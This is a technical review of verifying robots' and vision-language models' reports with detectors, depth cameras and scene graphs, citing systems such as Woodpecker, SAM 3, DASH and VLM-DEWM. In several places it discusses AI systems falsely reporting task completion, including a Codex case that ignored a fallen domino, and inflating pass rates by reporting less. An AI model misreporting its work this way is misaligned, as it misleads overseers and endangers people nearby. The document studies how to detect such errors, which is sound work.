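Coverage is 2 of 2 (100%) for the two stated claims and 3 of 5 (60%) with the assumed claims included. If there is no usable depth data for the steel sink, two tests are inconclusive and coverage drops to 1 of 5 (20%). A log that recorded only failures would look the same in all three cases.

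Now suppose the robot's elbow pushed a wine glass off the counter while the wrist camera was facing the sink. Every check passes because the mug is upright in the sink and the gripper is empty, but there is broken glass on the floor where the person is about to walk. The robot never stated the most important claim, that it had damaged nothing, and nobody tested it.

Weighting the claims makes such a gap visible. If the developer gives "nothing was knocked over" a weight of 5, "in the sink" 3, "the right mug" 2 and the other two claims 1 each, the total is 12. The tested claims account for 5 of the 12, so weighted coverage is 42%. The weights are a judgement, and an average can still hide a serious omission, so the robot should also log the untested claim with the highest weight. In this kitchen, comparing images from the camera above the counter before and after the task would reveal the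 missing glass, but not a glass that cracked and stayed upright.

Unweighted coverage is also easy to inflate. Adding "there is a mug" and "there is a sink", which a detector can test, raises coverage from 3 of 5 claims (60%) to 5 of 7 (71%) without improving safety. Coverage is comparable only between reports split into claims by the same rules.

A robot can improve its pass rate, like its false-claim rate, by reporting less, for example by saying only "My gripper is empty". Prabhu and colleagues therefore score each VLM answer for both truthfulness and helpfulness. They split the answer into objects, attributes and relations, and compare these with a scene graph built from a detailed human description of the picture. Truthfulness is the share of the answer's claims that agree with the graph or the picture. Helpfulness is the share of the correct answer's content that the model supplied.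 The two scores had a correlation of only 0.1 across 12 models, all now old.

The truthfulness score was too high by 11% on average, mainly because of the detector that matched claims to the picture. Without that detector, the score was too low by 15%, because no description covers everything in a picture. Coverage counts the tests that ran, regardless of their quality.

### Free text and separate fields

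A robot can skip much of the splitting if its model produces structured output. In *VLM-DEWM* (2026), the model outputs separate fields for its proposed action, its beliefs about the world, the effects it expects and its confidence, and the system treats them all as a hypothesis to check. The expected effects are especially useful because the model outputs them before the arm moves, so it can't adjust them to fit the outcome. If they include inside(mug, sink) and empty(gripper), the software can check both conditions after the action.

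A form also limits what the robot can report. In *RUIBench*, Codex declared the task complete but mentioned a fallen domino in free text. A form with fields only for "dominoes placed" and "task complete" would have had no place for the fallen domino, the one fact that exposed the error. A sensible form has fields for the expected claims, allows "unknown" as an answer, and keeps a free-text field whose contents go through the splitter.

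The greater danger is that well-formed output looks verified. Guo and colleagues' review of language in robots gives the example of ViLaIn, a system that translates an instruction and a view of the scene into a formal planning problem. The problem can be parsed and solved even when its objects and starting conditions don't match the scene. A parser can confirm that inside(mug, sink) has a valid relation and two known objects, but it would also accept inside(sink, mug).

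Guo and colleagues give the example of Statler, a system that keeps a written record of the world for later reasoning. Statler may update its record from the meaning of an attempted action, without a separate observation that the action succeeded. In the kitchen, the command "place the mug in the sink" would lead it to store inside(mug, sink), even if the mug had fallen on the floor. A false report of completion would then match the record, because both came from the same command. Guo and colleagues contrast this with DECKARD, where a language model proposes how the world can change, but the system counts a change as verified only after the agent has reached it in the environment.

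In 76 of the 105 papers that Guo and colleagues reviewed, researchers checked the language's content against the scene or a physical constraint. In just 30 papers, an observed outcome led to a revision that changed a later attempt. Guo and colleagues chose the papers to cover different mechanisms, so these shares don't estimate how common the practices are in robotics.

Storing attempts and observations separately fixes the problem with a record like Statler's. *RegenHarness* keeps recent observations apart from accepted facts, and it accepts a fact only after a check passes for the right task, attempt and version of the record. The checker doesn't receive the planner's conclusions. A planner's sentence "the cup has been grasped" can guide the next action, but it can't serve as evidence of the grasp.

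### A report tied to its evidence

Wang and colleagues also used *RegenHarness* on a real inspection. A person gave a four-legged robot a voice request to check an office storage area. The robot walked a 17.62 m route and, according to its supervisor software, arrived 0.11 m from the target. It then turned in steps and saved eight images. It stored them with their capture times, records of each turn, a check that the body was still, and a checksum for each file (a number computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does). A VLM, Qwen3-VL-Plus, examined the images and reported that boxes were obstructing a passage. The robot sent the text and four of the images to a group chat, walked back and spoke the result. The mission took about 4 minutes 20 seconds, and one mission identifier links all its records.

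These links are good evidence that the robot took the pictures during this mission, at about the recorded time and place, and that the files haven't changed since. The place is slightly less certain than the 0.11 m suggests, because that distance comes from the robot's own position estimate, which Wang and colleagues note is not an external measurement.

The links don't show that the VLM described the pictures correctly, because a checksum would still match if the report had called the boxes a sofa. Wang and colleagues confirm that the photographs show the boxes. But "obstructing a passage" also depends on how much room is left, and they describe no measurement of the gap. Comparing a depth reading of the gap's narrowest point with a minimum width fixed in advance would test that claim.

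Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between sensors or models require independent judgement. They propose an experiment to compare false completion claims with and without their evidence rules, but give no results. The warehouse mission therefore shows that a robot can tie a report to its evidence, but not how many false reports this prevents.

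## Check named objects with a detector

Many claims in a robot's report name an object, and the most basic test is whether that object is there. If the kitchen robot reports a blue kettle on the counter and there is no kettle, its claims about the kettle's colour and position can't be right either. An object detector can test for the kettle in four steps.

1. **Take the noun from the claim.** "The blue kettle is on the counter" gives "kettle" and "counter".
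2. **Query the detector.** The software sends it the noun and a camera image from the time the claim refers to. Each box that comes back has a score between 0 and 1.
3. **Apply a threshold.** The software compares the highest score with limits that the developer fixed in advance.
4. **Accept, reject or abstain.** A score above the upper limit supports the claim. If no box reaches the lower limit, the software rejects the claim. Anything in between leaves it undecided until there is better evidence.

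### Woodpecker and what followed

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used an early form of this check to correct what VLMs wrote about photographs. A language model listed the main objects in the VLM's text. The open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO looked for each one and counted the bounding boxes, and another model answered questions about colour and position. The software turned the results into short statements such as "There is no dog", and the language model rewrote the text to agree with them. The system had no option to abstain.

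The researchers tested it on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in a photograph. They used 300 questions per setting, half about objects that were present. The absent objects were random in one setting and plausible in another, meaning they often appear alongside objects in the picture. The table shows the results for mPLUG-Owl, a VLM that answered "yes" to almost everything. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

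| Setting | Present objects affirmed (of 150) | Absent objects affirmed (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, before correction | 142 | 106 |
| Random, after correction | 117 | 8 |
| Plausible, before correction | 145 | 126 |
| Plausible, after correction | 119 | 26 |

Correction removed most of the false answers, but it also lost about 25 true ones in each setting. Three times as many false answers remained when the absent objects were plausible, and a VLM's language prior tends to make it report plausible objects that aren't there.

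In the random setting, the four VLMs in the test initially affirmed between 35% and 95% of the objects that were present. After correction, all four affirmed between 77% and 79%. The corrected answers were essentially the detector's, regardless of the VLM's original answer. A check that always overrides the report therefore can't be more accurate than its detector.

*Woodpecker* also left uncertain claims untested, because it prompted the language model to extract only objects that the text described with certainty. It would not have checked "There may be a knife in the basin," although a person about to reach into the basin would want that claim tested first.

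The later system *GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) runs the detector before the VLM answers and writes its output into the prompt, with one line per object giving a rough position and a score. Counting accuracy rose by 6.2 to 7.5 percentage points in four of five small VLMs and fell in the fifth. Leaving out the scores helped four of the five. Prompting with the detector's output can improve a report, but the detector is then no longer an independent check. The VLM may repeat mistakes from the list, so later agreement with that list is weak evidence that the report is correct.

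Ma (2027), in *HKVLM*, keeps the detector as a veto and lets the system abstain. A small trained network judges whether the best-matching image region really supports the named object, and the system asserts the object only if it does. On POPE, the share of absent objects that the system asserted fell from 59% to 14% for random objects, but only from 67% to 42% for plausible ones. Ma also proves that a veto can never improve results on objects that are present, because all it can do is withhold answers:

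correct answers after the veto = correct answers before it − correct answers it withholds

In Ma's tests of locating objects from descriptions, the veto cost 2 to 5 percentage points, from a base of only about 40%.

### The report can steer its own check

A closed-vocabulary detector recognises a fixed list of objects learned in training. COCO, a widely used set of labelled photographs, covers 80 kinds of object, including "cup" and "sink" but not "kettle" or "spatula". A detector with this list can't test the kettle claim, so the lack of a kettle box isn't evidence that the kettle is absent. The software has to check the list first and mark the claim "untested" if the object isn't on it.

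An open-vocabulary detector avoids this problem by accepting the object's name as text. Grounding DINO encodes the text and the image, combines them, and selects the image regions that best match the text. However, that text comes from the same report the detector is supposed to check.

Suppose the VLM mistakes a steel jug for a kettle. If the software then prompts the detector with "kettle", the detector may well put a box around the jug, because it is the most kettle-like object in view. The VLM's error has then influenced the check meant to catch it. A closed-vocabulary detector with both "jug" and "kettle" on its list would have selected between the two labels without using the VLM's report.

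Developers can restore some of that choice by also querying rival names. If the robot reports a kettle, the software queries "kettle", "jug" and "teapot", and accepts the claim only if "kettle" scores clearly highest on that region. The rivals should come from a list written in advance or from confusions seen in testing, because the VLM may leave out the right name if it generates them.

### Detector scores for absent objects

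*Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) describes an early form of the problem. The researchers gave Grounding DINO phrases such as "white patch" for a tumour in a brain scan and "brown spot" for disease on a coffee leaf. When nothing in the image matched the phrase, the detector often returned a box anyway. The false boxes with appreciable scores usually covered a large part of the image, so the researchers could remove most of them by relative size.

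That filter suits medical scans better than a robot's wrist camera. A box that covers half the picture is suspicious when the camera is a metre from the counter, but a real mug can fill half the picture just before the gripper closes on it. The developer would have to set the size limit according to the camera's distance from the object.

Changing the score threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, used Grounding DINO to establish which objects were in a large set of photographs, and published three of its scores:

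| Word given to the detector | What the picture showed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "umbrella" | An umbrella | 0.612 |
| "handbag" | A shopping bag | 0.598 |
| "flag" | A flag | 0.408 |

Any threshold low enough to accept the real flag also accepts the false handbag. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the handbag and rejects the flag. At 0.6, the detector rejects the handbag by a margin of 0.002, but it also rejects the flag. Khayatan and colleagues explain that the score depends on an object's size, how prominent it is and whether something partly hides it. A small, real object can therefore score lower than a large lookalike.

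They accepted scores above 0.6, treated an object as absent if the detector returned no box, and passed everything in between to a VLM, which examined the boxed region. The VLM got both the flag and the handbag right. For a robot, the middle band is the important part of this design, and either a second model or another camera view could check those cases.

### SAM 3's presence score

Older detectors use one score for two questions: is the object in the image, and is it in this box? SAM 3, a model from Meta that finds and outlines every instance of a named object, separates them. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, explain that the first question needs context from the whole image, while the second concerns one small region. One component, the presence token, therefore estimates only whether the named thing appears anywhere in the image. Other components each propose a region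 and estimate how well it matches, assuming that the thing is present. SAM 3 then multiplies the two:

final score = P(object is in the image) × P(this region matches, if the object is in the image)

If the presence score for "kettle" is 0.3 and the jug scores 0.9 as the best region, the final score is 0.27. That is below the cut-off of 0.5 used in the paper's tests, so SAM 3 reports no kettle. (These scores are invented.)

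Carion and colleagues scored the yes-or-no answers about whether a phrase matched anything with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance. SAM 3 scored 0.82 and people scored 0.94. If half the phrases matched something and errors were equally common on both halves, these scores would mean error rates of 9% for SAM 3 and 3% for people.

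Training on absent objects contributed more to this result than the presence token did. In separate, shorter training runs, adding the token raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82. Adding up to 30 "hard negatives" per image, which are plausible phrases that match nothing in the image, raised the coefficient from 0.44 to 0.68. A developer who trains a detector for one kitchen should therefore include pictures of that kitchen with labels that name missing objects and mark them as absent.

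On a 100-point scale that combines how well a system judges whether an object is present with how accurate its boxes are, SAM 3 scored 55.7. People scored 74.0, the best version of the detector OWLv2 scored 24.5, and a small version of Grounding DINO scored 3.4. The test ignored every detection with a confidence score below 0.5. This penalises a detector that can give a real flag only 0.408, so part of the gap reflects how the detectors scale their confidence scores. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, which few robots carry.

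A low presence score still doesn't prove that an object is absent. SAM 3 also outputs a map of which pixels match the phrase. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that this map can locate camouflaged objects and structures such as edges even when the presence score suppresses their detection. A clear glass on a steel draining board might cause a similar conflict. Software that reads both outputs can abstain when they disagree.

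### What one check achieves

The benefit of a detector depends on three numbers: the share of named objects that are absent (a), the share of present objects that the detector finds, known as its recall (r), and the share of absent objects that it wrongly boxes (b). The share of accepted claims that are false is then

false share of accepted claims = a × b / [a × b + (1 − a) × r]

In a hypothetical example, a robot names 1,000 objects, and 10% of them are absent. The detector finds 93% of the objects that are present and wrongly detects 20% of the absent ones.

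| | Detector finds it | Detector finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 837 | 63 | 900 |
| Object absent | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 857 | 143 | 1,000 |

Without the check, 10% of the claims are false. Of the 857 claims the detector accepts, 20 are false, or about 2.3%. But the detector also rejects 63 true claims, about 6% of the total. These make up 44% of all rejections, so a rejected claim is only slightly more likely to be false than true. A rejection is therefore a better reason to recheck a claim than to delete it.

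Two detectors with the same false share can reject very different numbers of true claims, so a developer can't tell them apart by reporting the false share alone. *Woodpecker*'s corrected answers in the plausible setting affirmed about 79% of present objects and 17% of absent ones. With those rates, the false share would again be about 2.3%, but the check would reject 189 true claims instead of 63.

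Rejections also become less reliable as the VLM improves. If only 2% of named objects were absent and the detector stayed the same, the false share would fall to 0.4%, but about 81% of rejections would be wrong.

The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the VLM's, so that the detector wrongly boxes 20% of absent objects whether or not the VLM has claimed to see them. But if one model mistakes a shopping bag for a handbag, the other probably will too. When the two models share errors in this way, more than 2.3% of the accepted claims are false.

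### DASH finds only the errors that a detector catches

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) presents a very large collection of real images in which a VLM reports an object that a detector does not find, which seems like ideal evidence on this question. For each of 380 object types, the software first produces 50 queries likely to mislead the VLM. In one version, a language model describes scenes usually associated with the object. In the other, an image generator adjusts a picture until the VLM answers that the object is present while the detector, OWLv2, gives it a low score.

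The software then searches a web-scale image collection for real photographs similar to each query. It keeps a photograph only if the VLM answers "yes" and OWLv2's highest score is at most 0.1. Finally, it looks for more photographs like the ones it kept, applies the same two tests, and groups the results.

For three VLMs, this produced more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 groups. Some of the errors make sense, such as one VLM reporting shallots in pictures of modern kitchens. Others are hard to explain, such as another VLM reporting a leopard in pictures of beads. Errors like the shallots matter for a kitchen robot, because the room alone was enough to suggest the object.

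To check the detector's reports that an object was absent, the researchers looked at ten random images per object from one set. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. The detector had missed some ordinary kitchen items, including pots and faucets in plain view. The researchers also re-examined 137 images from POPE where a VLM had answered "yes" and the official label was "no", and found the object in 35. Errors in benchmark labels can therefore make a VLM look worse than it is, and some of *Woodpecker*'s remaining "false" answers may have been true.

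The selection rule has a larger consequence. For an object that is truly absent, there are four possible combinations of answers:

| | Detector finds nothing | Detector finds the object |
|---|---|---|
| VLM answers "yes" | DASH keeps the image; a detector check would catch the error | DASH discards the image; a detector check would miss the error |
| VLM answers "no" | DASH discards the image | DASH discards the image |

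The top right cell contains the cases where both models are wrong. DASH can't identify them, because it has no other evidence about what is in the picture and treats the detector's box as a sign that the VLM was right. Suppose a VLM wrongly reports a kettle in 100 pictures. If the detector makes the same mistake in 10 of them, DASH keeps 90 pictures. If it makes the same mistake in 70, DASH keeps 30. The two collections would differ in size, but a reader couldn't tell from either one how many shared errors DASH had discarded.

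The very low threshold makes the discarded group larger. A robot that required a score of 0.4 would correctly reject some of the false objects that scored between 0.1 and 0.4, but DASH also discards those. Augustin and colleagues had a good reason to set the threshold low, because they wanted few pictures that really contained the object. But to count shared errors, people have to label a sample of pictures chosen without using the detector's answer.

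### Claims that something is absent

"Nobody is in the way" turns the test around, because the claim passes when the detector finds nothing. An error here can send the arm into a person. A detector also finds nothing when it overlooks someone, so an empty result is only as informative as the detector's recall in that particular view. If p is the chance, before looking, that a person is there, then

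chance that a person is there after an empty result = p × (1 − r) / [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − b)]

In another invented example, a person is in the way 5% of the time, and the detector reports a person in 10% of views that contain nobody.

| View of the person | Recall | Chance that a person is there after an empty result |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 0.3% |
| Half hidden by the fridge door | 40% | 3.4% |
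| Almost entirely hidden | 10% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the detector is no more likely to report a person when one is present than when nobody is there, so an empty result doesn't change the probability that someone is present. Recall averaged over many clear photographs would hide this. *Woodpecker* did not account for this problem and wrote "There is no dog" whenever the detector returned no box.

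*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) measured how often detectors overlook unexpected objects. The study used 179 street photographs, each with one labelled object that doesn't belong on a road, such as a toy. Its queries were worded generally, which suits an absence claim because a robot can't list everything that might be in its way. The study counted any box as a detection if it scored at least 0.1 and overlapped the object closely enough.

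| Words given to the detector | Objects missed by Grounding DINO (of 179) | Grounding DINO's false boxes | Objects missed by YOLO-World (of 179) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 | 1,888 | 157 |
| "object", "animal", "person" | 12 | 2,540 | 95 |
| "object on the street" | 17 | 2,033 | 46 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 61 | 1,562 | 170 |
| "something on the street" | 79 | 2,400 | 139 |

With the best wording, Grounding DINO found 93% of the objects, but it also drew about 14 false boxes per picture. Some of those boxes may mark real things that the dataset doesn't label, but a robot that stopped for every box would still rarely move. Grounding DINO missed a third of the objects when prompted with "obstacle on the street", the phrase closest to what a robot needs to know. The best wording also differed between the two text-prompted detectors. Faster R-CNN, an older closed-vocabulary detector,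 missed 142 of the 179 objects.

These counts somewhat overstate the danger, because a box in roughly the right place counted as a miss if it fitted the object badly. A robot that only needs to know whether to stop could use such a box.

Mütze and colleagues then used an image generator to replace the objects with thousands of invented ones. An object's location affected detection more than what the object was. Most scenes produced no misses, while a few produced misses almost every time, whatever object the generator put there. A robot therefore gains little by checking ten frames from the same position. If misses were independent, a detector with 93% recall would overlook an object in three frames only about once in 3,000 tries. If the location causes the misses, the detector may overlook the object in all three. Moving the camera gives a better second test, and developers should measure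 recall separately for each place where the robot works.

The software also has to handle the word "no" itself rather than pass it to the detector. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *What "Not" to Detect*, showed that detectors can draw the same box for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". They trace this partly to training captions, which rarely contain negation, and partly to models giving little weight to words such as "not". Their extra training raised Grounding DINO's score on descriptions of missing features from 22.5 to 29.7 out of 100, which is still low. To test "there are no knives on the counter", the software should query "knife" and treat any box on the counter as evidence against the claim. A query for "counter without knives" may return a box around a counter that has knives on it.

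## Check positions and relations with depth and a scene graph

A detector can show that a kettle is in the picture, but not that it is on the counter. To check that it is on the counter, the software has to measure the positions of both objects and apply a geometric rule to them. If either object is out of view, the software has to use that object's last position stored in the scene graph.

### From a mask to a position

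A segmentation model such as SAM 3 first produces a mask, the set of pixels in the colour image that show the object. The software then reads the depth d at each of those pixels. A pixel in column u and row v shows a point at

X = (u − u₀) × d / f, Y = (v − v₀) × d / f, Z = d

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. If f is 600 pixels and the depth is 50 cm, a pixel 90 columns to the right of the centre shows a point 7.5 cm to the right of the camera's axis.

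These coordinates are relative to the camera, which moves with the wrist. The software converts them to coordinates fixed to the robot's base, using the joint angles and a calibration of the camera's position and angle on the arm. If the calibrated angle is wrong by one degree, a point 50 cm away shifts by about 9 mm. This error mostly cancels when the software compares a mug and a sink in the same image, because both shift together, but not when it compares a mug the robot sees now with a sink it recorded from another camera position.

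Masks often include some background around an object's edge, so software can use the median depth over the mask. The median stays within the object's depth range as long as fewer than half the pixels are wrong.

### Measured depth against a VLM's estimates

Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*, tested how much a depth camera improves on a VLM's own estimates. They used a camera that records colour and depth to photograph 151 tabletop scenes, each with one to five objects, such as blocks, bottles, tools or a cup. To get reference positions, they photographed each scene again with printed markers. Software can use a marker's known size to calculate its distance. They did not give the models these second pictures.

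In the first setup, six VLMs used only the colour image to name the objects, locate them in the picture and estimate their distance from the camera. In the second, the VLM named the objects, SAM 3 outlined them, and the depth camera supplied the median distance within each outline. The table gives the distance errors. RMSE is the root mean squared error, which rises sharply when a few errors are very large.

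| VLM | Median error, VLM alone | Median error, depth camera | RMSE, VLM alone | RMSE, depth camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97 mm | 11 mm | 166 mm | 91 mm |
| GPT 5.4 | 152 mm | 12 mm | 241 mm | 84 mm |
| GPT 5.4-Mini | 139 mm | 12 mm | 216 mm | 90 mm |
| GPT 5.4-Nano | 159 mm | 14 mm | 261 mm | 104 mm |
| Qwen 3.6 | 192 mm | 12 mm | 228 mm | 93 mm |
| Qwen 3-VL | 414 mm | 12 mm | 520 mm | 119 mm |

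The median error, averaged over the six models, fell from 192 mm to 12 mm. Naming got only slightly worse, with GPT 5.4 finding 96% of the objects on its own and 94% in the second setup. An error of 12 mm is small enough for most claims about a kitchen counter, but estimates that are typically off by 10 to 40 cm can't support a claim such as "the sink is 40 cm away". Newer VLMs may estimate distance better.

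Some errors were still very large with the depth camera. With GPT 5.4, the RMSE was seven times the median error, whereas it would be about one and a half times the median if the errors were normally distributed. An error of 37 cm on one object in 20 would explain the difference. Masks on the wrong object are a likely cause, because errors in the image position show the same pattern. Adding SAM 3 lowered GPT 5.4's median position error from 17 to 15 pixels but raised the RMSE from 49 to 78 pixels. A developer should look at the largest errors in the robot's own kitchen before setting any limits, because the median doesn't reflect them.

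Using the whole mask helped limit these errors. When Saccon and colleagues took the depth from only the pixel at the centre of the box, GPT 5.4's RMSE rose from 84 to 209 mm. They also tried replacing the depth camera with Depth Anything 3, a model that estimates depth from the colour image. Its median error averaged 71 mm, which is lower than the VLMs' error but about six times the error with measured depth.

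In the SAM 3 setup, the VLM under test also wrote the phrases that specified what SAM 3 should outline, so a mistaken report could influence the mask, just as it can influence a detector. The researchers also tried SAM 2, which outlined every region without a phrase and before any region was named, so the report couldn't influence the masks. With this method, the median error for GPT 5.4 rose only from 11.6 to 17.5 mm.

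### Relations as geometric tests

Once objects have positions, a predicate such as on(mug, counter) can be checked by comparing coordinates. *VLM-DEWM* gives a test for each of three common relations. For each test, the last column of the table adds a kitchen case where it would give the wrong answer.

| Relation | Test | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| On | The upper object's centre lies within the lower object's horizontal extent, and the vertical gap between them is below a limit | A counter with a raised back edge fails, because the test measures from the counter's highest point |
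| Inside | The first object's bounding box lies within the second's along all three axes | A spoon standing in a mug fails because its handle sticks out |
| Near | The distance between the two centres is below a limit | Two large trays fail even when their edges touch |

These tests also don't check what is holding an object up. A mug that the gripper holds just above the bottom of the sink passes the "inside" test, so confirming that the robot has put it there also requires checking that the gripper has let go.

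"Left of" and "in front of" depend on the viewpoint. If the robot and the person face each other across the counter, a mug that is to the left of the kettle for the robot is to the right of it for the person. The software should store positions in coordinates fixed to the room and convert them to the viewpoint used in the claim.

Contact is harder to check because depth cameras can't resolve very small gaps. Even Rasool and colleagues' wrist camera, which had almost 3 mm of noise at 62.5 cm, couldn't reliably distinguish fingers touching a mug from fingers 1 mm away. Force and gripper readings are better evidence of contact.

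### A proximity test that favours poor sensors

*VLM-DEWM* tests whether two objects touch by asking whether their measured positions are compatible, given the uncertainty of each. It stores each object as a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the spread around the centre in three dimensions. The test statistic is

D² = (μ_B − μ_A)ᵀ (Σ_A + Σ_B)⁻¹ (μ_B − μ_A)

If the uncertainty is σ_A for one object and σ_B for the other along every axis, and errors on different axes are independent, this simplifies to

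D² = gap² / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

If the two positions coincided and the errors were normally distributed, D² would follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one per axis. It would be below 7.815 in 95% of measurements. The software rejects the relation if D² is higher.

Suppose a robot claims that two objects are in the same place, but their measured positions are 5 cm apart. With an uncertainty of 1 cm per object and axis, D² is 25 / (1 + 1) = 12.5, so the test rejects the claim. With an uncertainty of 3 cm, D² is 25 / (9 + 9) = 1.4, so the test does not reject it.

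| Uncertainty per object and axis | D² for a 5 cm gap | Result | Largest gap that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 12.5 | Rejected | 4.0 cm |
| 2 cm | 3.1 | Passes | 7.9 cm |
| 3 cm | 1.4 | Passes | 11.9 cm |
| 5 cm | 0.5 | Passes | 19.8 cm |

Passing the test means only that the measurements can't rule the relation out, so the test accepts more claims when the sensor is worse. *VLM-DEWM* interprets the threshold as 95% confidence that the relation holds, but the 95% is the share of true relations that the test accepts. It doesn't limit how many false relations the test accepts.

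A better test also requires precision, so that a poor sensor leaves claims undecided instead of approving them. Suppose the claim is "the mug is within 5 cm of the kettle", and each object's position has an uncertainty of 1 cm. The uncertainty of the gap is then about 1.4 cm, and a one-sided 95% margin is 1.645 times that, or 2.3 cm. The software accepts the claim if the measured gap is at most 2.7 cm, rejects it above 7.3 cm, and marks anything in between as inconclusive. If the uncertainty is 3 cm per object, the margin is 7.0 cm, so no measurement could support the claim.

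**The uncertainty has to describe errors in position.** For nearby objects, *VLM-DEWM* instead uses the spread of the object's surface points, so a large object gets a large uncertainty however well the camera measures it. This is partly justified because the centres of two large objects can be far apart even when the objects touch, but it makes the 95% threshold meaningless.

For example, a chopping board 40 cm wide and a coaster 8 cm wide might lie side by side, 6 cm apart. If the camera records points spread evenly over both, their standard deviations along the line between them are 11.5 and 2.3 cm. The centres are 30 cm apart, so D² is about 6.5 and the software classifies them as touching. The published update formula also shrinks the covariance each time the robot sees the object again. After ten looks with full weight, the variances are a tenth as large. If someone then pushes the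 coaster up against the board, the centres are 24 cm apart, D² is about 42, and the software classifies them as not touching. To avoid both mistakes, a developer can store an object's size separately from its position error, and estimate the error by measuring objects at known positions.

### Where the graph gets its relations

Measured positions help only if the scene graph stores them. *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) defines a 3D scene graph as one in which every node points to the part of the 3D map it occupies. Software can recalculate the relation between two of these nodes whenever a report mentions it. In some robot systems, however, a VLM writes the relations as text, and nothing compares them with the map.

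Early systems used the graph to check plans and assumed the graph was correct. SayPlan (2023) started with a finished scene graph and ran a language model's plan through a simulator built on it. *VeriGraph* (Ekpo, Levy and colleagues, 2024) didn't need a finished graph because GPT-4V wrote one from a single image. A language model then proposes actions, and the software tests each one against the graph. For example, if a spoon is in the mug, the robot has to remove the spoon before it moves the mug. After each permitted action, the software updates the graph as if the action had succeeded.

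GPT-4V got every object and relation right in all the scenes with blocks, but in only 65% of the kitchen scenes. These errors limited the benefit of checking:

| Task | Success without checking | Success with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Stack all the blocks | 35% | 65% |
| Arrange blocks to match a picture | 67% | 86% |
| Arrange a kitchen to match a picture | 50% | 55% |
| Follow a spoken-style instruction | 73% | 65% |

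Ekpo and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row partly to errors in the graph. When they supplied correct graphs, the planner with checking succeeded in nearly all cases. If the graph omits the spoon, the software won't stop the robot from moving the mug. These figures come from actions simulated on a graph, so they measure plan quality, not what a robot did.

Current VLMs may write better graphs than GPT-4V, but using a VLM's graph to check the same VLM's report has a more basic problem. Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, asked 13 models 9,839 questions about 1,162 indoor and outdoor scenes. They also gave each model the list of objects and had it write a scene graph of the same picture. On relations such as "left of" and "behind", GPT-5.2 scored 65 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 72. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so these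 scores are probably lower than the models can reach.

In about 10% to 12% of cases, a model's answer agreed with its own graph and both were wrong. Comparing the two would have missed all of these errors. When Li and Yu gave each model its own graphs along with the picture, all but one model answered less accurately than with the picture alone. All the models improved when given correct graphs.

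A VLM-written graph can still help a robot notice that it doesn't know something. *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents SG-CoT, in which a language model looks up objects and relations in the graph before it acts. If the person asks for "the mug" and the graph contains two, the robot can ask which one they mean. Many reports imply that the robot identified the object the person meant, and a depth camera can't test that.

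In 400 simulated tabletop trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash, SG-CoT completed 78% of tasks, compared with 68% for the best competing method. Without relations in the graph, it completed 44%. It was weakest on duplicated objects, where it asked for clarification in 77% of trials but completed only 51%. The VLM generates all the relations in one pass, without a geometric test afterward. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that this could introduce false relations with real objects, which they did not test.

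*KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) calculates the relations in software, but gives them to a VLM as evidence instead of using them as a test. It selects up to eight images from a recording of a robot's attempt. For each one, it adds detected objects, a simple diagram of the scene from above and a list of relations, such as which object is in front. The VLM then answers questions about what went wrong. The share of correct answers on whether the attempt had failed rose from 52% to 88% in simulation, but only from 83% to 84% on recordings of real robots.

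The system estimates depth from single colour images, which gives the order of objects from near to far but not their distances in centimetres. It also has no "inside" or "on top of" relation, so it couldn't check whether the mug is in the sink.

| System | Source of the relations | Measured positions test them? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpo and colleagues | VLM, from one image | No | Check a plan |
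| Rana and colleagues | VLM, from one image | No | Find ambiguous instructions |
| Hosseinzadeh and colleagues | Software, from detections and relative depth | No | Explain a failure afterwards |
| *VLM-DEWM* | VLM proposes them | Yes | Check before and after each action |

### One cycle of checking in VLM-DEWM

The system in *VLM-DEWM* stores relations in a graph and links each object to its measured position. In its real-robot test, an arm had to pick up a gear and fit it onto a shaft. Each action goes through five steps.

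1. **Propose.** The VLM outputs the action ("pick up the gear"), a belief about the present scene ("the gear is on the table") and the effect it expects ("the robot is holding the gear").
2. **Validate.** The software confirms that the output has all the required fields, that the gear and the table exist in the graph, and that their stored positions pass the "on" test. If anything fails, the VLM has to try again.
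3. **Execute.** The arm moves, and the software watches for forces that indicate a collision or a failed grasp.
4. **Commit.** The software changes the stored record only if the force readings indicate success and a new observation shows the expected change in position. After a pick, the gear must move with the gripper. After a placement, it must lie still within a set distance of the target.
5. **Roll back and compare.** If either condition fails, the software restores the earlier record and writes a discrepancy report. This lists missing and unexpected relations and any object more than 5 cm from its expected position. The VLM uses it to plan a recovery.

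In one trial, the researchers made the gripper drop the gear on the way to the shaft. The expected state was "holding the gear" but the observed state was "idle", a mismatch that a fixed table in the software classifies as a slip. The earlier record was wrong even after it was restored, because the gear was no longer where the robot had picked it up, so the robot had to search for it before trying again.

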